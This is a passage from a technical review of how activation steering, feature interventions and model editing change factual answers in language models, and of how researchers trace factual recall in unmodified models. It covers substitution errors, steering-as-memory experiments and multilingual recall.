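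In a made-up example, a model scores "Paris" at 12 and "Rome" at 11 as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which gives Paris a probability of 73 per cent. Steering that adds 2 to the score for "Rome" gives Rome 73 per cent instead, and doubling the steering strength raises that to 95 per cent. If the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, "Rome" might start at 4 against 12 for "Shakespeare", and the same steering would have almost no effect.

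| Strength $\alpha$ | Probability of "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower | Probability of "Rome" for the author of *Hamlet* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Weak steering should therefore produce wrong answers that look sensible, because it changes the answer only where the promoted one already scored close to the model's top choice. Stronger steering produces the same name where it does not fit. At still higher strength the model repeats itself, because the vector acts at every token and keeps favouring "Rome" after the model has just written it. A vector for a tone of voice promotes no particular answer, but it still shifts the candidates' scores unevenly, so it will tend to first change answers where the model's second choice was close behind.

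### What changes in earlier layers

Real models do normalise. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 divide the state by its root-mean-square size before each attention and MLP block, and again before the output layer. Apart from a fixed rescaling of each coordinate, the next block receives

$$\frac{h+\alpha v}{\mathrm{RMS}(h+\alpha v)}$$

so the state's direction matters more than its length, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out. A large vector also crowds out the state it joins. If $\alpha v$ is at right angles to $h$ and equally long, the sum is 1.41 times as long as $h$, and normalisation cuts everything $h$ contributed to 71 per cent of its former size. If $\alpha v$ is twice as long as $h$, only 45 per cent remains. Strong steering towards Rome thus strengthens "Rome" and weakens "Paris" at once, and it becomes harder to tell a strengthened competitor from a weakened signal.

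Vu and Nguyen also show that the state's length tends to grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed length changes the state proportionally more in early layers than in late ones. A vector added early then passes through all the later layers. Their attention patterns depend partly on the steered state, and their MLPs respond to it non-linearly, so doubling the vector does not necessarily double its effect on any score.

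### Texas becomes California

Interventions in the middle of a model can still produce very orderly errors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained an auxiliary network to represent the activity of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, then traced which features contributed to an answer.

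The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace included groups of features for Dallas, for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin", which suggests that the model found the state first and then its capital. The model also seemed to use a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

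| Intervention on the Dallas prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |

"Sacramento" would be correct for the same question about Oakland, so it is a neighbour substitution. The researchers promoted California, which does not appear in the answer. The output alone does not show whether the intervention changed the state from Texas to California or merely promoted the word "Sacramento". Asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would help to distinguish the two, because the model should answer Los Angeles only if the swap changed the state.

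When the Dallas features are suppressed, the model still names a capital, but of the wrong state, whereas suppressing the "say a capital" features makes it give the wrong type of answer. Whether a wrong answer is the right type can therefore reflect which part of the computation the researchers disturbed, at least in this prompt.

Other interventions in the same study produced similarly orderly errors. One prompt listed academic references, and the model completed the year of a paper as 1995, using features that add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers substituted features for adding 9 and 9, the year became 1998. Another prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. After the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model apparently fell back on the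 alternative diagnosis it had represented, gallbladder disorders, and suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions were also strong. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, and they needed six times the natural activation to make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite. Some swaps in the capital experiment also needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the inserted features did not represent a US state.

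### Answers about people who do not exist

Steering can also cause a wrong answer by making the model answer a question it would otherwise decline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in the Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't recall facts about. The same features responded to basketball players, films, songs and cities. The unsteered chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. When the researchers turned up the known-entity feature, the model invented facts about him.

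Across 100 questions about entities that the 2-billion-parameter model did not know, the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, so the Wilson Brown example makes its effect look stronger than it was. The unknown-entity feature had a much stronger effect, raising refusals to almost 100 per cent. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the state they were added to, which is large enough for normalisation to matter.

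Ferrando and colleagues also studied upper-layer attention heads that extract a subject's attributes. These heads normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name even when the model knew the person, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it. Steering can therefore interfere with how a model extracts attributes even when the steering vector contains no fact.

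Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it has no record of him. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified". But turning up the features for unknown names was not enough to make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, so the account is incomplete.

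An answer like "chess" fits the question but is not evidence about stored facts, because there was no fact to retrieve. The vector removed the refusal without promoting "chess", and the model then gave an answer of the right type.

The same thing seems to happen without steering. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. The model declined to answer when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough.

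### A fact stored as a vector

The California swap works because the model already stores the capital of California. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested a different task, supplying a fact that the model does not store, on Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

A user might say "My dog's name is Pepper" in one conversation and ask about the dog in another. To store the fact, Jumle took three ordinary follow-up remarks and ran the model on each twice, once after the statement about the dog and once without it. The stored vector was the difference between the model's states in the two runs, averaged over the words of the remark. In the later conversation, which did not contain the statement, the system added the vector at three late layers whenever the topic matched the original topic.

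With the topic check, about 98 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts matched the unsteered replies token for token, even with strong steering. Without it, only 6 per cent matched in the smaller model and 10 per cent in the larger. The failures on related prompts therefore come from the vector itself, not from applying it at the wrong moment.

Twelve items were facts, such as names, a job and a home town. The test prompts included requests that needed the fact but didn't ask for it, such as a birthday message to the user's sister. Jumle counted a reply as clean use if it was coherent and used the right value as a fact about the user.

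| Replies to prompts that need the fact | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean use, fact in the prompt | 96% | 98% |
| Clean use, best strength of the stored vector ($\alpha=1$) | 15% | 12% |
| Fact mentioned but not used cleanly, $\alpha=2$ | 89% | 86% |

At low strength, the model usually answered that it did not know. At $\alpha=2$, a typical reply to a question about the dog's name began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vector contained the right word, so these failures are repetitions, not substitution errors. A random vector, another item's vector and a vector made from a neutral sentence never produced the name.

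According to the arithmetic above, a range of steering strengths should make the model say the name once, in the right place. That range hardly exists here, probably because a reply needs ordinary words before and after the name. A vector that is applied at every position and is strong enough to make "Pepper" the most likely token where it belongs will often do the same at the next position.

Jumle attributes the failure to averaging. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can attend to it again at each new word and use what the question requires. A stored vector is a fixed average of the prompt's effect across questions, so it keeps only what is the same for every question, which for a fact is little more than the word itself.

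Two further results support this explanation. When the logit lens was applied to the stored vector, the fact's word ranked among the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network, and at half depth its median rank was about 70,000 out of some 248,000 tokens. Jumle also put the fact in the prompt and used patching to see where the answer came from. Copying the state at "Pepper" into a run where the dog was called Rocky changed the answer completely, while copying the state at the later word "dog" had no effect.

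The vector did not help with yes-or-no questions either. Without the memory, both models answered "no" every time they were asked whether the dog was called Pepper or whether it was called Max, which scores 50 per cent on a balanced test. With the fact in the prompt, they scored 94 per cent, but no strength of steering raised the score above 50. In the larger model, strong steering shifted the answer scores towards "yes" by about the same amount whether "yes" was right or wrong, as would be expected if its effect did not depend on the question.

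A language model from the same family as the tested models graded the replies, so Jumle had four others grade them again. Three agreed about the facts. Jumle excluded the fourth because nearly half of the replies it marked as using a name did not contain that name. Both tested models are from the same family, and larger or other models may behave differently.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached a compatible result using a different method. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model towards 50 kinds of behaviour and compared this with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

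The researchers conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply biographical knowledge. But the score measures how well a reply matches the persona, and steering also made the text much less coherent, so a low score for Marie Curie could come from garbled text as well as from missing facts. They also steered at only one layer.

### Dislikes that come back as likes

Some of Jumle's stored preferences came back reversed. With "I can't stand jazz music" stored, the larger model recommended Miles Davis, Bill Evans and Chet Baker when asked for music to cook to. The text that Jumle subtracted when making the vector caused the reversal.

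| Text subtracted from "I can't stand jazz music" | What remains in the vector | Change in replies, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite, "I'm a huge jazz fan" | The attitude | +0.23, +0.25 |
| An average of eight parallel dislikes (rock, classical and so on) | The topic, jazz | −0.38, −0.37 |
| Nothing | Both, with the topic stronger | −0.25, −0.31 |

The table shows the change in score from replies without the memory, on a scale from −1 for a coherent reply that goes against the user's taste to +1 for one that respects it. Subtracting the opposite statement removes jazz from the vector and leaves the dislike. Subtracting other dislikes removes the dislike and leaves jazz, so the vector makes the model recommend jazz. This second kind of vector lowered the score for all seven dislikes that Jumle tested on the smaller model and all eight on the larger. For preferences stated positively,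 all three vectors raised the score, as expected if negation is the problem.

The jazz recommendation is an intrusion. The vector promoted jazz from the start, but someone who believed that it meant "dislikes jazz" could easily conclude that the model had retrieved the preference and then ignored it.

### Exam scores before and after steering

Larger tests record only how many answers a steered model gets right. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on three questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They steered the models towards 14 styles, such as concise or humorous, with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description of a style into changes to several features. On average, accuracy fell from 64 to 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86 to 73 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter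 one. The "educational" style had the worst result, lowering the smaller model's accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 per cent. Asking for the styles in the prompt did not reduce accuracy on average.

An accuracy of 24.7 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give, does not by itself show a complete loss of knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues also counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent replies often lacked it. Coherence under the educational style averaged 1.7 out of 5, so the replies counted as wrong include both false answers and broken text, in unknown proportions.

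Angular steering gave nearly the opposite result. It rotates the state within a chosen plane instead of adding to it, so the state's length stays the same. Vu and Nguyen rotated the states of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees and tested the models on six short benchmarks. Scores mostly stayed close to the unsteered level and sometimes rose above it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on every benchmark at rotations between 160 and 280 degrees.

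Each benchmark had only 100 questions. For a random sample of that size, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points, so modest losses could go unnoticed. The method also rotated a state only if it already pointed towards the target feature, in this case a direction for refusing requests. States from harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the method may have left many states unchanged on exam questions.

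The models in the two studies overlap in size, so size alone does not explain the difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it varies the method and the strength within one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. Mirror steering acts only on tokens whose state falls on the wrong side of a boundary, and moves each state in proportion to its distance from that boundary. Target steering uses the same boundary but moves every such state to one fixed value.

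| Method, at the strength chosen for use | MMLU, steering towards honesty | MMLU, steering towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

At higher strengths, uniform steering towards compassion reduced accuracy to below 25 per cent. Selective steering was not enough on its own to protect accuracy. Target steering towards honesty lowered it by 16 points because many neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of the boundary and the method moved them all the way to the target. Mirror steering moved tokens near the boundary only slightly.

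Herbster and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept conversation at least about 90 per cent as coherent as usual, yet uniform steering for honesty still lowered the score by 13 points. A steered model can therefore write acceptable prose while answering far more questions wrongly, and substitution errors would be hardest to notice in such a model.

Steering worked best at layers 26 and 29 of 80, and strong uniform steering towards compassion beyond layer 30 badly damaged the text. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength, which may be too high for the smaller model.

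In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) search over layers and strengths for each method. In their standard setting, before reporting results, they reject any combination that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Side effects measured after this filter should be milder than those of a tool at its default strength, even if the vectors are equally good.

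None of these studies reports which wrong answers the steered models gave. Siu and colleagues score factual questions by accuracy or by the share of replies without invented claims, and neither measure identifies the wrong answers. A single score can also count a right answer as a failure. Vu and Nguyen found that steered models often reached the correct number on a set of arithmetic problems but wrote it in the wrong format.

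On a multiple-choice exam, the missing information would be easy to collect, because each reply with a valid tag already contains a letter. Wrong choices that match the unsteered model's second choice would again point to a weakened signal. If wrong choices cluster on one letter even after the researcher reorders the options, the vector biases the model toward that letter, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Replies without a tag and replies in which the model corrects itself partway through each need a separate count.

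## Tracing factual recall in unmodified models

Before researchers can conclude that an edit or steering vector disturbed one step of recall, they need to get two things from unmodified models: evidence that the step exists, and some idea of what goes wrong when it fails on its own. The main early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept their general account of recall but changed several details.

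### Where the information flows

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and about as many that GPT-J did. They first blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the subject in a band of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the band through the network. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

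To see what the subject's state contains, they read it through the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, the share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For the average of GPT-2 XL's input vectors for the subject, it was only 4 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token removed about 88 per cent of the related words, while switching off attention removed less than 30 per cent. This is the main evidence that enrichment happens and that early MLPs produce most of it.

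The count measures relatedness rather than truth. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The subject's state can therefore contain a neighbouring country before the model has selected anything, so a neighbour substitution may begin before extraction.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues passed what each attention layer added at the last token through the output layer. In GPT-2 XL, the top word matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the facts. The rate fell to 30.2 per cent when the last token could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5 per cent when it could attend to the subject but not to itself or the other words. In the subject's state, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average out of about 50,000 tokens, though a few answers ranked very far down could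 inflate that average. Attention moved the answer to first place, so it was doing more than copying the most prominent word.

They then tested whether extraction needs enrichment. They took the subject's states from an early layer and fed them to attention in all the later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. The extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. It fell much less when they did the same to the other words, as long as the first layer had processed them.

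The two steps overlap, because attention stores some facts as well as selecting them. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head already linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. A ROME edit changes only an MLP and leaves those links in place, which might contribute to reversions. However, this experiment involved no edits and included only facts the model got right.

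### The additive account

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that attention extracts more than the one attribute the question asks for. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the score of an answer is approximately a sum:

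$$z_a \approx \sum_c u_a \cdot r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is what component $c$ (an attention head or an MLP) adds at the last token, rescaled by the final normalisation, and $u_a$ is the output layer's row for answer $a$. Splitting a head's contribution further by the tokens it attended to separates what came from "Colosseum" from what came from "country".

Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if it takes at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. Subject heads promote facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. One promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country. Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many countries, or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both, and the MLPs at the last token also promote answers of the right kind. The researchers acknowledge that the tenfold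 boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

The right answer scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. In the made-up example below, each adds 3 to the score of every word it supports. The percentages assume that these three words are the only candidates.

| | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject (Colosseum) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| From the relation (country) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
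| Both together | 6 (91%) | 3 (4.5%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Subject's contribution removed | 3 (49%) | 3 (49%) | 0 (2%) |
| Relation's contribution removed | 3 (49%) | 0 (2%) | 3 (49%) |

Removing the subject's contribution leaves Italy tied with Spain, and choosing Spain would be a neighbour substitution. Removing the relation's contribution instead leaves Italy tied with Rome, and choosing Rome would be a wrong-attribute error. The risk of error is higher than these ties suggest, because there are many other countries. If fifty countries had Spain's score, Italy would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. Halving the subject's contribution, rather than removing it, still leaves Italy ahead of Spain by 79 to 18 per cent, so the model becomes less confident before its answer changes.

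The real scores follow the same pattern. For the Colosseum prompt, Pythia-2.8b ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. For the Eiffel Tower, it ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Both kinds of wrong answer already rank just behind the right one in an unmodified model.

#### Removing one source at a time

Chughtai and colleagues also cut the direct path from each group of components to the output. They cut only that path because other components tend to compensate when a head is removed entirely. The next table shows three of their results, converted from average loss to a typical probability of the right answer (the geometric mean across prompts).

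| End of the prompt | Intact | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

Subject heads hardly matter for questions about sports but are essential for questions about nutrients, and relation heads show nearly the opposite pattern. The same damage could therefore cause different errors on different questions, and testing only one relation would give a misleading picture of the model.

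The experiment measured how much probability the right answer lost but did not record which wrong answer gained it, so the substitutions in the Colosseum example remain predictions for this model. The nearest direct test covers only one prompt, the Dallas prompt from Lindsey and colleagues. Suppressing the subject's features gave the wrong capitals, and suppressing the relation's features gave words of the wrong type, as the additive account predicts.

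#### How independent the sources are

The account assumes that removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged. Facts that change over time, such as who held a position in a given year, can test this assumption because the date can affect the answer through the subject's state or by a more direct route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that weakening the route through the subject did not strengthen the direct one in Llama, Qwen, Ministral or DeepSeek models. The changes in the direct route were small, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

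In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads that favoured the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the words of the relation. Information about the athlete had already moved to the word "sport". When they blocked that transfer, one of these heads went back to promoting a fixed list of sports. In a model like this, removing the subject heads would still leave information about the subject, so neighbour substitutions might be rarer than the simple sum implies.

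Models may also extract broader properties than a single relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) studied linear maps fitted to turn a subject's state into the answer for one relation. When applied to subjects from other relations, the maps extracted broad properties. For example, the maps for a capital city's country and a food's country both extracted "the country of X". If a model's own heads are equally coarse, they could confuse the country where someone was born with the country they represent, a wrong-attribute error that fits the question. Heads also differ in how specialised they are. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its signal is in single heads.

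### When an unmodified model is wrong

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines which step fails when models make ordinary mistakes. The researchers gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Llama 2 got about half right, and the other two got about a quarter right.

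For each mistake, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token in each layer. If the true answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to extract it. Otherwise, they classed the mistake as an enrichment failure.

| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
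| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Nearly all the questions that the models answered correctly also passed the 1 per cent test, so the test does detect something related to success. But it is lenient, because the top 1 per cent contains 320 tokens in Llama 2 and about 500 in the others, enough for a long list of countries. "France" could pass because the model has identified the subject as a place, without identifying which country it is in.

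Taking the best rank over all layers makes chance passes more likely still. If the answer's rank were random and independent in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1 per cent at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27\%$$

For GPT-J's 28 layers, the chance pass rate is about 25 per cent. Correcting for chance passes at these rates would lower the share of extraction failures from 78 to about 70 per cent in Llama 2, and from 33 to about 11 per cent in GPT-J. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers the chance rate, but answers such as "France" and "English" are common words, which raises it. Running the same test with answers that belong to other subjects would measure the actual chance rate. Answers that the logit lens misses would instead inflate the share of enrichment failures.

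#### The causal test

Yu and colleagues next looked for the components that caused the mistakes. They added random noise to the subject's input until the model ranked the true answer above its original one, then swapped individual states between the noisy and original runs. The influential states came mostly from lower MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers at the end of the prompt for extraction failures. The wrong answer therefore gains its advantage in different places in the two classes, which the logit-lens test alone could not have shown.

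It is less clear that the noise restored the right fact. If the noise were strong enough to hide the subject, the model would rank the two answers by how common they are in general, and the true one would come out ahead fairly often. It did so in 55 per cent of the trials for extraction failures and 14 per cent for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that the model was one step from the right answer, but it could also mean that the noise had hidden a misleading name. Counting how often the true answer became the most probable of all, not just more probable than one rival, would help decide between these explanations.

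The two classes also differ in the association between subject and answer, which Yu and colleagues measured by the inner product of the subject's and answer's input vectors.

| | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In extraction failures, the subject is strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one. Enrichment failures tend to involve obscure subjects, and the answers are often nonsensical. Yu and colleagues also write that the model is less certain when enrichment fails, but their table shows lower average entropy, which means more certainty, for enrichment failures than for extraction failures. The difference is small, and these averages do not support using certainty to tell the two failures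 apart.

This gives a reason to expect different faults to produce different wrong words, as in human naming, where either of two steps can fail. But nobody sorted these models' mistakes into neighbours and wrong attributes, so we still can't link internal causes to types of error.

### What newer models have changed

The broad layout has held up well. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two active sites in all the language models it tests, one in early layers at the subject and another in middle-to-late layers at the last token. In vision-language models of the LLaVA type, only the late site is active when the subject is shown in a picture, although the language model inside them uses both sites for text input. The proposed explanation is that these models cannot use the early MLPs for a subject shown in a picture. An edited vision-language model may therefore make mistakes that the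 edit did not cause.

The role of the early MLPs varies more across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. GPT and Llama models fitted the older account. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention at the subject helped more than restoring early MLPs.

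Their tests gave mixed results. Cutting out the Qwen models' early attention during the tracing barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the method and report that a stronger intervention, setting the attention output to zero across five layers, supported their conclusion. The models in their main comparison had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an MLP edit reaches the same step in every model.

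#### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) make the most substantial revision in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at Merkel's name, so that no later layer could add to it, and still have the model answer "German". On average this was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama and at about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Enrichment for one fact therefore finishes early, as Geva and colleagues had thought.

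Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers that the state needs to pass through. They sent Merkel's state through a few chosen layers and gave all the others the states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The shortest routes they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input vector as one. At least one layer was skipped in 33 per cent of the routes in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen. Recalling a fact seems to require several layers working together rather than a single layer that holds it.

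About 80 per cent of cases also had a second, longer route, which ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The search was not exhaustive, so more routes may exist. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the later routes in normal operation or only when an experiment blocks the first.

This redundancy weakens two common inferences. A layer may contribute to an answer even if disabling it leaves the answer intact, because another route can take over. Editing a layer can also change an answer even if the fact wasn't stored there, since the usual route may pass through that layer. A backup route could restore the original answer after an edit, but testing this would require an edited model.

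### Larger models and facts they cannot reach

All these tracing experiments need access to the model's internals, and most used small models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead studied the largest models through their answers. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, ten questions about each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts.

A model counted as encoding a fact if, after reading the original article up to where the name appeared, it could supply the name or answer a question inserted there. It counted as knowing the fact only if it answered four questions without the article, two in the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of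 them.

In Google's open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, and a growing share of the remaining errors came from recall. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 2, the more capable model, made relatively more extraction errors than GPT-J.

The two distinctions are not equivalent. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions, and this difference alone widens the gap between encoding and recall. Reversing a question also changes its subject. A model that enriches "Oasis" with the Boardwalk may fail to enrich "Boardwalk" with Oasis, so what Calderon and colleagues call a recall failure can be an enrichment failure inside the model. Chughtai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B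 is A": the heads that extract B from A do not extract A from B.

Two other results suggest that many of the facts were stored but hard to retrieve. The reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones when both were multiple-choice. When the reasoning-trained models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Rare facts gained the most from reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-read. But it directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

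*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. Recall quality rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of how often the topic appeared in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models filled in a template with invented details. Under the additive account, such answers look like what the relation would produce with almost no contribution from the subject, but the study did not trace the models' internals.

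### The same question in another language

Multilingual models add a step missing from the English-language account. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts, each expressed in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered a non-English question correctly, the logit lens at the last token usually showed the English answer first, as the top prediction at about layer 21 of 28. The answer in the question's language replaced it only in the last few layers.

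The model got 21.3 per cent of the multilingual questions right. In 21.7 per cent of its mistakes, it had the correct English answer in the middle of the network but lost it when converting it to the other language. In the other 78.3 per cent, the correct English answer never reached the top. The model may therefore give a wrong name in Japanese because it retrieved the right answer and then translated it badly, a cause that neither enrichment nor extraction covers.

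The model could produce better translations. When Lu and colleagues explicitly asked it to translate the same answers, it got 56.1 per cent right. They took the average difference between its states during translation and during factual recall, and added this vector at layer 21. The model then gave the right final answer to 68 per cent of the questions for which it had found the English answer, up from 40 per cent.

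The larger group of mistakes seems to involve the relation. By layer 16, an English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top reading at the last token for 43 per cent of English prompts but only 33 per cent of prompts in other languages. The researchers raised this rate by adding a second vector at layer 3, averaged from prompts that included five worked examples, and the model then produced more correct English answers. Together the two vectors increased accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The same vectors worked across relations and languages, so they cannot have supplied the individual answers and must have helped the model use facts it already had. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than adding the vectors.

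These results come from one small model and rely heavily on the logit lens, but other work points to similar faults. *PolyFact* (2026), reviewing earlier tracing studies, attributes many gaps between languages to models failing to bring the prompt into a shared representation or to turn the shared answer back into words. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that models seldom recall a fact consistently across languages if they fail to match the names of its entities. That failure would involve the subject and occur earlier than the weak relation signal in Lu and colleagues' model.

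Larger models also answer inconsistently across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the distribution of answers shifted with the language of the question in all four. If an edited model gives the new answer in English and the old one in German, the inconsistency may therefore predate the edit.

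## Tracing factual recall in edited models

Errors caused by an edit are in one respect easier to trace than ordinary errors, because the researcher knows exactly which weights changed and can run the unedited model on the same prompt for comparison. With ROME, the researcher can also use the update formula to predict which other questions the edit is likely to affect.

### Why the new answer leaks

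A ROME edit changes the output for any key $k$ by $s(k)(v_* - Wk_*)$, where $v_*$ is the new value and $s(k)$ measures how well $k$ matches the edited subject's key, $k_*$. Rescaling the keys shows what counts as a match:

$$\tilde{k} = C^{-1/2}k$$

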